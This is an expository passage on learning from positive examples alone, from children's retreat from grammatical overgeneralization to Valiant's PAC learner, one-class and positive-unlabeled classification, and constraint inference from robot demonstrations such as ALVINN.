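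The experiments differed in what participants heard the experimenter say beforehand. In the first, they heard no adjectives of the "asleep" type. In the second, they heard two of the made-up ones, three times each, in sentences like *The pig that was ablim moved to the star*. In the third, they heard the same two adjectives equally often, but in sentences like *The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself moved to the star*. *The ablim and proud of himself hamster* is ungrammatical whatever "ablim" means, so the speaker had to put the adjective after the noun. The table gives the share of answers that put the adjective before the noun.

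| Type of adjective | Heard none beforehand | Heard *that was ablim* | Heard *that's ablim and proud of himself* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, like "asleep" | 20% | 14% | 31% |
| Real, like "sleepy" | 78% | 90% | 94% |
| Made up, like "ablim" | 62% | 24% | 89% |
| Made up, like "chammy" | 88% | 94% | 99% |

Six sentences were enough to reduce how often participants said phrases like *the ablim pig* from 62% to 24%. They avoided this word order about as much with the two made-up adjectives they hadn't heard beforehand as with the two they had, so they had learned something about the whole type of adjective. When the sentences included "proud of himself", which explained the word order, participants discounted the evidence and put "ablim" before the noun 89% of the time. Entrenchment predicts the same effect in the second and third experiments, because participants heard "ablim" in the same position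 equally often in both.

These adults already knew how "asleep" and "afraid" behave, and a child learning the first such adjective would presumably need more than six sentences. But young children do seem capable of the reasoning. Boyd and Goldberg cite an experiment by György Gergely and colleagues in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light with her head. Most later copied her if her hands had been free, but used their own hands if hers had been holding a blanket.

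*Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (Samara and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of preemption and entrenchment. It reports five studies with adults and children, using artificial languages in which each learner received only one of the two kinds of evidence. A poster by Samara, Wonnacott and Ambridge, *Statistical learning of restricted generalizations in an artificial language*, illustrates the method with 80 adults who learned the language of a frog called Freddie. Each sentence is a verb followed by one of two particles, "gos" or "kem". Learners heard the verb "chila" ("bounce") 64 times with "gos" and never with "kem", and they heard another verb 32 times with each particle.

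For half the learners, the particles were near-synonyms. With "drop", for instance, "gos" gave *he dropped the ball* and "kem" gave *he made the ball drop*. So Freddie could have said *chila kem* each time but said *chila gos* instead. For the other half, "kem" meant that the ball dropped by itself, so *chila gos* and *chila kem* described different events. All the learners then rated *chila kem*, along with a new verb they had never heard with either particle.

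Learners in the first group rated *chila kem* lower than the new verb with "kem", and the data were about 139 times as likely with such an effect as without one. In the second group, the data were about 11 times as likely without an effect as with one. Hearing "chila" 64 times without "kem" seems to have made no difference to these learners, probably because they had never seen anything bounce by itself in Freddie's world and so had no reason to expect the sentence. In a model like Perfors and colleagues', which treats each use of a verb as a random draw from its patterns, all 64 uses would have counted as evidence.

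All five published studies found preemption. None found entrenchment, and three gave positive evidence that it had no effect. These results are unusually consistent for a question that rating studies had left open for years. Entrenchment could still work slowly, since 64 repetitions are few compared with the thousands of times a child hears "cry".

Tachihara and Goldberg (2025), in *Learning Unacceptability*, looked for preemption in students learning a real language. Over three days, undergraduates in Spanish classes read correct sentences without feedback, and afterwards they rated the corresponding incorrect sentences lower than unrelated incorrect ones. Their conference paper, *Language learners' unacceptability judgments improve with repeated exposure to acceptable sentences* (2022), gives figures for what appears to be the same study. Each of the 61 participants read correct sentences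 related to two of four common mistakes, such as choosing the wrong one of Spanish's two verbs for "to be". On a scale from 0 to 100, this lowered ratings of the corresponding mistakes by about 4 points on average and by about 6 among intermediate students. Beginners and advanced students showed no reliable change.

The drop was small. Before the three days of reading, the same students had already rated correct sentences about 24 points above incorrect ones. Unlike native speakers, they also didn't slow down when they read a mistake. Since Spanish teachers had helped choose the mistakes, the reading may have reminded students of rules they had learned in class. The study shows that adults can become stricter about incorrect sentences by reading only correct ones, but it can't separate preemption from entrenchment, because the correct sentences counted as evidence under both accounts.

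### Counting exceptions instead

The linguist Charles Yang doubts that children treat the absence of a sentence as evidence against it. Most verbs are rare, so a child will never hear most of them in most of the patterns they allow, and these gaps are a poor guide to grammar. He proposes that she counts how many words follow a rule and how many don't, and extends the rule to new words only if there are few enough exceptions. Under his *tolerance principle*, a rule that could apply to *N* words can have at most *N*/ln *N* exceptions. For 100 verbs, that is about 21.7, so the rule can have up to 21 exceptions. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, note that Yang means the principle to cover any learning of rules with exceptions, not just language.

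The formula comes from an argument about speed. Yang assumes that a speaker looking for the right form of a word searches a list of exceptions, starting with the most frequent, and applies the rule only if the word isn't there. A longer list therefore delays every regular word. Without a rule, the speaker needs a list of all *N* words. *Deriving dynamical systems for language based on the Tolerance Principle* (2022) states the conjecture that children choose whichever arrangement has the shorter expected access time.

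Suppose word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Finding a word in a list of 100 then takes 19.3 steps on average. With a rule and 21 exceptions, an exception takes 5.8 steps on average and a regular word takes 21. If 21% of the words a speaker needs are exceptions, the average is 17.8 steps, so the rule saves time. With 30 exceptions the average rises to 23.3, and memorizing every word would be faster. The break-even point is between 23 and 24 exceptions, and *N*/ln *N* approximates it, where *N* is the number of words.

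The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this could solve Baker's paradox. A child is learning which verbs allow the pattern of *give the library the books*. Yang counts a verb as an exception until the child has heard it in that pattern.

| Verbs she considers | Verbs known | Not heard in the pattern | Exceptions allowed | Does the rule survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verbs, at first | 100 | 18 | 21 | Yes |
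| All verbs, after learning 60 more long ones | 160 | 78 | 31 | No |
| Short verbs only | 90 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Long verbs only | 70 | 68 | 16 | No |

At first the child's rule covers every verb, so she says *donate the library the books*. As she learns more long verbs like "donate" and "contribute", the exceptions exceed the limit and the general rule fails. She then tries the rule on smaller groups of verbs, and it holds only for short ones. She stops making the error because her vocabulary has grown, without being corrected or hearing "donate" more often. She still uses absence as evidence, but she counts only how many verbs lack the pattern, not how often each verb has occurred without it.

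The ten short exceptions are a problem, however. A child learns that "go" is irregular from hearing "went", but no sentence shows her that "say" is an exception to the rule for short verbs, so the rule goes on producing *Don't say me that*. Yang's supporters can reply that the child keeps dividing the verbs until "say" falls into a group with no rule. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) turns this idea into a procedure. None of the five German plural endings covers enough nouns to count as a general rule, so the procedure sorts nouns by gender and sound and applies the test again within each group. Using a procedure also answers the complaint that a linguist can choose *N* to get the desired result, as long as the procedure uses the same features a child would.

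The assumptions about speed are harder to defend. People may not search their memory one word at a time. The calculation also assumes that exceptions are spread evenly among common and rare words, but English irregular verbs include many of the most common ones. If the exceptions were exactly the most common words, a rule would always save time, so there would be no limit on the number of exceptions. Each exception would keep its place in the full list, and a speaker would search only the exceptions before applying the rule to a regular word, which came after them in the full list anyway.

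Defenders of the principle answer mainly by citing its successful predictions. In a 2016 experiment, Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport taught children nine made-up nouns. Under the principle, a rule for nine nouns can have at most four exceptions and still be extended to new ones. Children who learned four exceptions generally extended the rule to new nouns, and children who learned six generally didn't. The principle predicts this result, but so does the simpler hypothesis that children follow whatever most words do, since five of the nine nouns obeyed the rule in the first group and three in the second. *The Greedy and Recursive Search* adds that children treat a word-formation rule as either productive or not, as the principle requires. But the ratings of verbs are more graded, with "tumble" rated between "fall" and a made-up verb.

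Yang also explains "asleep" differently. People say *fell right asleep*, as they say *right behind the door*, so a child could group "asleep" with phrases about place, which don't go before nouns either. This may well help children with the real adjectives. But participants in Boyd and Goldberg's experiments never heard *right ablim*, and they still used "ablim" quite differently depending on whether they had heard it followed by "proud of himself".

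### Frequency, competing forms and meaning

When experimenters control the input, hearing competing forms (preemption) reliably makes people more cautious about generalizing, but mere repetition (entrenchment) doesn't. Repetition can matter more with real verbs. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* examined verbs beginning with "un-", which children overgeneralize in errors such as "unsqueeze". The study found that preemption predicted how unacceptable nine- and ten-year-olds judged the ungrammatical forms to be, while entrenchment mattered only for borderline words such as "unbandage". The verb's meaning mattered in every analysis. *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization*, which tested children between three and six, likewise concludes that a full account needs preemption, entrenchment and verb meaning.

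Meaning probably contributes in two ways. It makes some verbs a poor fit for a pattern from the start, which would explain why people were strictest about made-up verbs of emotion. It also determines which sentences compete, since *made the baby laugh* can count against *laughed the baby* only if the child realizes that the two would mean the same thing. How often she hears the competing sentence then affects how sure she can be that the other is wrong. Hearing people say *make it overflow*, for example, could teach her that *overflow the spoon* is wrong, even though the meaning of "overflow" gives no hint of this.

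The need to say something new encourages learners to generalize. Perek and Goldberg (2017) found that learners of a miniature language extended words to new patterns when the patterns suited what they wanted to say, and held back when they had heard a competing form in the same situations. Two-year-olds have plenty to say and have heard few competing forms, so it isn't surprising that they overgeneralize.

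## Classifiers trained without negative examples, from 1984

In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant described a program that learns certain rules from positive examples alone and never accepts anything the true rule forbids. It starts with a rule so strict that nothing satisfies it and drops a condition only when a positive example fails to meet it, so it infers nothing from the absence of an example.

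The examples are random, but the learner knows nothing about their probabilities. Valiant requires only that, after a reasonable number of steps, the learner is very likely to have found a rule that accepts nearly all future examples, whereas Gold requires an exact answer.

The rules are *k-CNF formulas*. Each formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, and an item must meet all of them. Each clause uses "or" to join at most *k* simple facts or their opposites.

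Suppose an email assistant records three facts about each email: whether it is a newsletter, whether it is more than a month old and whether the user has starred it. The user is happy for the assistant to archive anything that is a newsletter or old, provided she hasn't starred it. Her rule has two clauses, "newsletter or old" and "not starred", and the longer one uses two facts, so *k* is 2. Leaving out trivial clauses such as "old or not old", there are 18 possible clauses with one or two facts. The program starts with all 18, which no email can satisfy at once because they include both "starred" and "not starred". It then deletes every clause that an archived email violates.

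| Email she archives | Clauses deleted | Clauses left | What the remaining clauses allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 18 | Nothing |
| Old newsletter, not starred | 6 | 12 | Old newsletters without a star |
| New newsletter, not starred | 3 | 9 | Any newsletter without a star |
| Old letter, not starred | 3 | 6 | Anything without a star that is a newsletter or old |

After three emails, the assistant has the right rule. Four of the six remaining clauses are redundant. For example, "old or not starred" follows from "not starred".

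The program's only mistake is failing to archive emails that it should. Every email she is willing to archive meets both clauses of her rule, so the program never deletes either one when it learns from her examples. Its rule may contain extra clauses, but any email that passes it would also pass hers. After the first example, the program wrongly leaves this morning's newsletter unarchived, but it never archives a starred email, however unrepresentative her examples are.

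Each time the program wrongly refuses an example, it deletes at least one clause, so with 18 clauses this can happen at most 18 times. By Valiant's formula, about 4,500 examples are then enough to be 99% sure that the assistant will refuse at most 1% of the emails she archives in future. With 20 facts instead of three, there are 800 clauses and about 161,000 examples are enough. If clauses can also contain three facts, the number is about two million. These are worst-case figures, but they show that considering more complicated rules can require many more examples. The 1% also refers to emails she actually tends to archive, so the assistant may go on refusing permitted kinds that hardly ever come up.

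The guarantee fails if the true rule isn't among the candidates. If the program considers only clauses with a single fact, the same three emails leave just "not starred". The assistant would then archive this morning's letter from her sister, which is neither old nor a newsletter. The same kind of error can occur if her rule depends on something the program doesn't record, such as the sender. Mistaken examples are also a problem. If she archives one starred email by accident, the program deletes "not starred", and no later example can restore it.

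### Classes closed under intersection

Valiant's approach suits classes of rules that are *closed under intersection*, which means that for any set of rules in the class, some rule in the class accepts exactly the items they all accept. The class of *k*-CNF formulas qualifies because putting the clauses of two formulas into one list gives another *k*-CNF formula. Ranges also qualify. For example, the overlap between "10 to 40 days old" and "30 to 90 days old" is another range, "30 to 40 days old".

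In such a class, the items that every remaining candidate accepts form the closure of the examples. This closure is itself a candidate, so the learner can adopt it as its rule and expand it as more examples arrive.

For other classes, staying within the closure can make the learner almost useless. Suppose the user allows the assistant to archive anything except mail from one sender, and the assistant has to work out which. The intersection of two such rules excludes two senders, so it isn't in the class. After seeing allowed emails from 14 senders, the assistant knows only that any other sender might be the forbidden one, so the closure contains only mail from those 14. The assistant therefore refuses every new sender, though the user would allow all but one.

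*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* uses a class like this to show that one wrong example can make a rule impossible to identify. If there are infinitely many senders and one example may be a mistake, the teacher can show one email from each sender. This sequence contains exactly one mistake under every candidate rule, so no learner can tell which rule is correct.

Some rules are easier to express as a list of alternatives, such as "newsletters from the gym, or old receipts". If the list never uses "not", Valiant's program can learn it, but it also has to ask the user questions. When the user archives an old newsletter from the gym, the program drops one fact at a time and asks whether the rest is enough: "May I archive any newsletter from the gym, whatever its age?" If the user says yes, it drops that fact for good. With three alternatives and 20 facts, it needs at most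 60 questions. But a "no" is direct negative evidence, so this program does not learn from positive examples alone. Valiant left open whether it could learn such rules without the questions.

### Drawing a boundary around the examples

Many classifiers work with measurements instead of yes-or-no facts. An engineer may have thousands of temperature and vibration readings from a healthy engine and none from a failing one. In *one-class classification*, the program draws a boundary around the healthy readings and treats anything outside it as suspect.

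Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, introduced a widely used version, the one-class support vector machine. It represents each example *x*ᵢ as a vector Φ(*x*ᵢ), in a space where similar items lie close together. It then looks for a flat boundary, given by a direction *w* and an offset *ρ*, with the examples on one side and the origin on the other. Given *n* examples, it solves this problem:

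minimize ½‖*w*‖² − *ρ* + (1/*νn*) Σ *ξ*ᵢ, subject to *w*·Φ(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *ρ* − *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0.

The first two terms push the boundary away from the origin and towards the examples, which keeps the accepted region small. Each *ξ*ᵢ measures how far an example falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and the last term penalizes that distance. The program accepts a new item if *w*·Φ(*x*) ≥ *ρ*. Although the boundary is flat in the new space, it can curve around the original readings.

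David Tax and Robert Duin's *support vector data description* looks for the smallest ball around the examples, with center *a* and radius *R*:

minimize *R*² + *C* Σ *ξ*ᵢ, subject to ‖Φ(*x*ᵢ) − *a*‖² ≤ *R*² + *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0.

Here *C* sets the penalty for leaving an example outside. The two methods produce the same boundary when *C* = 1/(*νn*) and both use the Gaussian kernel, the most common measure of similarity.

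Before training, the engineer chooses *ν*, a number between 0 and 1 that is roughly the share of healthy readings the program will reject. With 1,000 training readings and *ν* at 0.05, at most 50 fall outside the boundary. The program can therefore discard a few mistaken examples, which Valiant's program can't do, but it will also reject about one in 20 healthy readings in future. *ν* doesn't control how many readings from a failing engine the program accepts, and the training data contain no information about that.

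These methods assume that forbidden items lie where positive examples are rare. An agent that learns from a company's past payments which invoices to pay might mistakenly pay a duplicate of last week's invoice, because it looks like a typical payment. It might also refuse the legitimate annual insurance premium, because it is far larger than any other payment.

The smallest region that contains 95% of the positive examples lets in the fewest forbidden items if those items are spread evenly over the space. What counts as "evenly" depends on the units. If forbidden payments of up to $10,000 are spread evenly in dollars, 90% of them exceed $1,000. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale starting at $1, only a quarter do. A programmer who records the logarithm of each payment therefore changes the agent's assumptions about what is forbidden, probably without meaning to.

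### Comparing the examples with unlabeled items

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning replaces this assumption with data. Besides the positive examples, the learner gets unlabeled items, some positive and some negative, which show how common each kind of item is in general.

Suppose personal letters make up 10% of the emails a user archives and delivery notices make up 5%. A one-class method would treat letters as more typical of archived mail. But if letters are half of all her mail and delivery notices only 1%, letters are underrepresented in her archive and notices are overrepresented. If she would be happy to archive a fifth of all her mail, and the archived emails are a random sample of that fifth, then she would be happy to archive every delivery notice but only 4% of letters.

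Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, wanted to find proteins that were missing from a specialist database. The database listed proteins that belonged in it, but nobody had listed those that didn't. Their method starts by training an ordinary classifier to tell labeled items from unlabeled ones. Its score estimates the probability that an item with features *x* has a label. They assume that negative items never have labels and that every positive item has the same chance *c* of having one, whatever its features. It follows that:

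P(labeled | *x*) = P(positive | *x*) × P(labeled | positive, *x*) = *c* × P(positive | *x*).

Dividing the score by *c* therefore gives the probability that the item is positive. If the score is 0.2 and *c* is 0.25, that probability is 0.8. For example, out of 100 emails with the same features, the user would let the assistant archive 80. The user has so far archived a quarter of those 80, so 20 of the 100 have labels.

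A classifier that treated unlabeled emails as negative would classify all 100 as negative, since 0.2 is below the usual cut-off of 0.5. The right cut-off is 0.5 × *c*, or 0.125. Elkan and Noto also use the scores to train a second classifier, in which each unlabeled email counts as three-quarters of a positive example and one quarter of a negative one, because 60 of the 80 unlabeled emails are positive.

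To estimate *c*, they average the scores of labeled items held back from training. On simulated data, 20 such items gave an estimate of 0.1928, when the true value was 0.2. But the average equals *c* only if the features leave no doubt that these items are positive. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, call this assumption unrealistic. If the features of a typical positive item make it only 80% likely to be positive, the average is 0.8 × *c*. If *c* were 0.25, the estimate would be 0.2, and an email with a score of 0.2 would seem certain to be permitted when it is only 80% likely to be. This error makes an agent too permissive, which is more dangerous than making it too strict.

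### When some positives are more likely to get a label

Researchers call the equal-chance assumption *selected completely at random*, and it often fails. A user may archive half of her newsletters because they annoy her, but only 5% of her receipts, though she would be happy to see all of both archived. If she gets equal numbers of each, the average chance of a label is 27.5%. Dividing each type's chance of a label by that average gives receipts an 18% probability of being emails she wants archived, so the assistant doesn't archive them. The same calculation gives newsletters a probability of 182%, which is impossible.

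The weaker assumption, called *selected at random*, is that the chance of a label depends only on the item's features. Its name is easy to confuse with that of the stronger assumption. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) states that dividing every score by *c* follows from the stronger assumption. Under the weaker one, the assistant would have to divide each score by the *propensity score*, which is the chance of a label for that kind of email.

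But the data show only the product of the two probabilities. If 5% of receipts have labels, she may allow the assistant to archive all receipts but rarely archive one herself, or she may allow it for one receipt in ten and archive half of those. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) studied which further assumptions make learning possible when the labeling process isn't fully understood. *PUe* (2026) estimates propensity scores with a neural network and uses them to reweight the examples. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) instead uses a measure of confidence attached to the positive examples.

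Other methods first pick out the unlabeled items that look least like the positive ones and treat them as negative. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, do this for robots because they doubt that demonstrations meet the equal-chance assumption. This approach again relies on the assumption behind one-class methods, that negative items are unlike positive ones.

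### Estimating errors without negative examples

A learner that knows what share of the unlabeled items is positive can estimate a classifier's error rate without any negative examples. Suppose a user would let an assistant archive 20% of her mail, and a classifier accepts 90% of her positive examples and 25% of all her mail. The emails it correctly accepts make up 18% of her mail (90% of 20%), so the other 7% it accepts are emails she would not let the assistant archive. It also rejects 2% that she would allow, so its total error rate is 9%.

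No positive example can refute the rule "archive any email", but the same calculation shows that its error rate is 80%, because it accepts all her mail and only 20% of that mail is permitted. The unlabeled emails and the 20% figure together replace negative examples.

Marthinus du Plessis, Gang Niu and Masashi Sugiyama turned this idea into a method for training classifiers. Let *π* be the share of positives and let ℓ(*g*(*x*), *y*) be the loss, or penalty, when the classifier *g* gives the output *g*(*x*) to an item whose true label is *y*. With negative examples, the average loss, or *risk*, would be:

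*R*(*g*) = *π* E₊[ℓ(*g*(*x*), +1)] + (1 − *π*) E₋[ℓ(*g*(*x*), −1)].

E₊ and E₋ are averages over positive and negative items. The learner can't calculate the second term directly. But the unlabeled items are a mixture of positives and negatives in the proportions *π* and 1 − *π*, so it can treat all of them as negative and then subtract the positives' contribution:

(1 − *π*) E₋[ℓ(*g*(*x*), −1)] = Eᵤ[ℓ(*g*(*x*), −1)] − *π* E₊[ℓ(*g*(*x*), −1)].

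Eᵤ is the average over unlabeled items. Replacing each average with one computed from the training data gives an unbiased estimate of the risk of any fixed classifier.

When a flexible classifier, such as a large neural network, trains on this estimate, it can memorize the examples, accepting every labeled email and rejecting every unlabeled one. In the example above, the estimated share of forbidden emails that it accepts is then 0% − 20% = −20%. This is impossible, but training rewards memorization because −20% scores better than the 0% that a perfect classifier would get.

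Kiryo and colleagues observed this with images of handwritten digits. They treated even digits as positive and gave a network 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. The estimated risk on the training data fell below zero, while the risk on new digits went up. Their correction replaces the estimated loss on negative items with zero whenever it is negative:

*R̃*(*g*) = *π* Ê₊[ℓ(*g*(*x*), +1)] + max{0, Êᵤ[ℓ(*g*(*x*), −1)] − *π* Ê₊[ℓ(*g*(*x*), −1)]}.

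The hats mark averages over the training data. During training, the program also checks this difference in each small batch and, if it is too far below zero, adjusts the network to raise it. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks very quickly as the data grow. In the digit experiment, the corrected method ended with a lower risk on new digits than an ordinary network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits, all labeled. A large unlabeled sample can therefore be more useful than a few negative examples.

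### The share of positives

Kiryo and colleagues assume that *π* is known. The positive and unlabeled items don't determine it, even if every positive is equally likely to be labeled and the samples are unlimited. Suppose a user gets only newsletters and delivery notices. Newsletters make up 80% of the emails she has archived and 40% of all her mail. The table shows three possibilities.

| Share of all mail she would allow | Newsletters she would allow | Notices she would allow |
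|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 17% |
| 25% | 50% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% | 3% |

In every row, newsletters make up 80% of the permitted emails and 40% of all the mail, as in the data. Permitted emails could be any share of her mail up to 50%. A larger share would require more permitted newsletters than she receives.

Elkan and Noto write that the share of positives can be estimated if all items come from a single sample and some of the positives are then labeled. This provides one more number, the proportion of items that have labels. But that proportion is *c* × *π*, so the same value could come from a large share of positives that rarely get labels or a small share that often do. Their estimate of *c* separates the two cases only because they assume that any item with the same features as a labeled item is positive.

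It is enough to make the weaker assumption that at least one recognizable kind of item is always positive. In the table, this means she would allow all newsletters, so the share is 50%. This is also the largest share that fits the data, so an assistant that relies on the assumption interprets her behavior as permissively as possible.

Overestimating the share of positives can hide overgeneralization. If the true share is 20%, the classifier that accepted 90% of the positive examples and 25% of all mail wrongly accepted 7% of the mail. A learner that believes the share is 25% will estimate this figure at only 2.5%.

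### Tests of the assumptions in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, compared 17 PU methods and found that a small difference in how researchers prepare the data can matter a great deal. Suppose half of 1,000 emails are positive and half of those are labeled. If researchers remove the 250 labeled emails from the pool, only a third of the remaining 750 are positive. A method that still uses one half as the share of positives will subtract too much and underestimate how many negative emails it accepts.

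Many earlier comparisons had this flaw. In one test with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Wang and colleagues corrected six methods by putting the labeled items back into the pool, and five improved. The share of images classified correctly rose from 66.2% to 77.2% for du Plessis and colleagues' method, and from 74.3% to 77.7% for Kiryo and colleagues' method.

They also found that many papers had used negative examples to choose their methods' settings, although the methods are meant to work without them. On another CIFAR-10 task, the Holistic-PU method classified 81.8% of images correctly when the researchers chose its settings using true labels, but 50.2% when they used only positive and unlabeled items. Its other scores show that in the second case it was accepting nearly every image, an error that positive examples can't reveal. No method was best throughout, and some of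 the early, simple ones still did well.

*PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,880 evaluations of 18 methods on eight datasets, including some in which certain positives were more likely than others to be labeled. According to an online summary, this bias made every type of method worse. Methods designed for biased labels held up better when only 5% of positives had labels, but when half did, some methods that assume random labeling outperformed them. The benchmark also treats the true share of positives as known, according to the summary, and Wang and colleagues likewise do not study how to estimate it. Neither benchmark therefore shows how well these methods would work for an assistant that has to guess how much its user would allow.

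## Agents trained only on safe demonstrations, from 1989

A robot's actions affect what it sees next, unlike those of a program that sorts emails. If the robot has learned only from a person who does the task well, one small mistake can put it in a situation that person never faced, where it has no examples to follow.

### ALVINN

*ALVINN* (1989), by the computer scientist Dean Pomerleau, described a neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network used a coarse camera image and laser distance readings to choose a steering direction. After Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, it could drive the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus.

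He hoped to switch to real images recorded while a person drove. But he expected that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of getting back to the middle of the road after a mistake.

Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports that a person drove a van for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while a network learned to predict the driver's steering from the camera image. Researchers now call this method *behavioral cloning*. An ordinary learning program takes each situation the demonstrator meets as an input and learns to produce whatever the demonstrator did, which it treats as the correct output.

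The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings never included the view from near the edge. A driver could swerve on purpose, but then the network would also learn to swerve off the road, unless someone switched off the learning each time. (Later systems got such examples from people who took over when the robot went wrong.)

Pomerleau made the missing examples in software by shifting and rotating each camera image to create 14 more. These showed the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees off course. For each one, he calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

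These extra images were still positive examples, since each was paired with a correct action. Pomerleau could make them because he knew how the road would look from a meter to the left and how a van there should steer. The network learned how to steer when it was off center, but not that the roadside was forbidden.

Human drivers also make small mistakes. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains that the network trained on a rolling set of 200 images, some of which he replaced at random. Otherwise the set could have filled up with images from moments when the driver briefly steered the wrong way, because the network could never learn to fit them.

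Pomerleau trained a network to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had come to rely on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left. The driver's examples fit both following the road and keeping the ditch on the right, so the network could match them and still learn the wrong rule.

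Behavioral cloning doesn't teach a network what to do in places the demonstrator avoided. Suppose a person guides a robot arm around a laptop 50 times. If the arm later ends up above the laptop, the network will still produce some movement, but none of its examples will have covered that position. The recordings also look the same whether the person was protecting the laptop or just had no reason to reach over it. To tell these cases apart, the learner has to know what the person was trying to do.

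### What a detour reveals

Suppose a woman steers a robot through a small storeroom, moving it one cell at a time up, down, left or right. The learner knows that she wants to use as few steps as possible. The shortest route from start to goal takes four steps, but she takes six, going up the left side, along the top row and down to the goal.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
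| Top row | Used | Used | Used | Used |
| Middle row | Used | D | E | Goal |
| Bottom row | Start | A | B | C |

Four routes take four steps: through A, B and C; through A, B and E; through A, D and E; or through the left-hand cell of the middle row, D and E. She would have taken one of these if it had been allowed, so each must contain a forbidden cell. In the last route, that cell must be D or E, because she used the left-hand cell of the middle row.

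This still doesn't settle which cells are forbidden. There are 32 ways to sort the five unknown cells into allowed and forbidden, and 20 of them explain the detour. Forbidding A and D would explain it, as would forbidding C and E, and no cell is forbidden in all 20.

A second demonstration can help identify the forbidden cells. Suppose she moves the robot from B to the top of the same column. The direct route takes two steps, through E, but she takes four, going around through C and the goal. B and C must be safe, because she used them. E must be forbidden, because it is the only cell in between. The route through A, B and C contains a forbidden cell, so that cell must be A.

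Only D remains uncertain, and if D is forbidden, no further demonstration of this kind can show it. With A and E closed, D is useful only for cutting the top-left corner, which takes two steps whether or not she goes through D. Avoiding D doesn't make her route any longer, so it isn't evidence that D is forbidden.

### From detours to constraints

Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm for robots. A real robot has infinitely many possible routes, so the program samples them. It starts from a route that is more efficient than the demonstration and obeys every known constraint, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it more efficient, and repeats. It then searches for a way to mark each cell of a map as safe or unsafe so that every demonstrated cell is safe and every sampled route contains at least one unsafe cell. To check whether a particular cell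 must be unsafe, the program marks it as safe and searches again for a solution. If none exists, the cell is certainly unsafe.

A long route is weak evidence because, if it passes through ten unknown cells, it rules out only one of the 1,024 ways of marking them safe or unsafe, the one in which all ten are safe. The program therefore also samples routes that differ from the demonstration in only a short stretch. If such a route enters only one unknown cell, that cell must be unsafe.

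One test used a 5-by-5 grid, which has about 33.6 million possible sets of forbidden cells. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256 when the learner used only the cells the demonstrator had visited. When it also used the shorter routes the demonstrator had not taken, three sets remained. No other task could have distinguished those three, because no shorter route went through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

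Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit. If a robot moves at most 10 centimeters between recorded positions, the learner can be certain about no more than the outermost 10 centimeters of a forbidden area. Any route to the middle must first cross this outer layer, so that layer alone could explain why the demonstrator avoided the middle.

### Choosing between explanations

When several sets of constraints would explain a detour, a learner needs some way to rank them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with probabilities. They assume that the demonstrator usually picks good routes but not always the best one. The probability of an allowed route *ξ* with reward *R*(*ξ*) is:

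P(*ξ*) = e^(*βR*(*ξ*)) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of the same exponential over all allowed routes, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The larger *β* is, the more reliably the demonstrator picks the best route. Forbidding a cell removes every route through it and makes the remaining routes more probable. The best constraint removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

Suppose 60% of unconstrained routes would go through one cell and 5% through another, and ten demonstrations avoid both. Forbidding the first cell makes each demonstration 2.5 times as probable (1/0.4), and all ten together about 9,500 times as probable. Forbidding the second makes the ten together only 1.7 times as probable. This is the size principle again, with the expected frequencies coming from the learner's knowledge of the goal.

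Forbidding more behavior never makes the demonstrations less probable, as long as they remain allowed, so the best explanation could forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry's program therefore starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time, choosing whichever most raises the demonstrations' probability, as described in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the formula with a penalty for each added constraint. Someone has to choose the size of this penalty, which determines how much of the unvisited space counts as forbidden.

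Another approach treats the problem as positive-unlabeled learning. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) count every state in the demonstrations as positive. They then train a robot in simulation to maximize reward, and use the states it visits when it outscores the demonstrator as unlabeled data. Some of those states must be forbidden, but it isn't known which.

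Their first method relied on the equal-chance assumption, so it required the demonstrator and the simulated robot to behave alike wherever both were allowed to go. A detour breaks this assumption. In the storeroom, the woman used the top row, which a robot trying to save steps would have had no reason to use.

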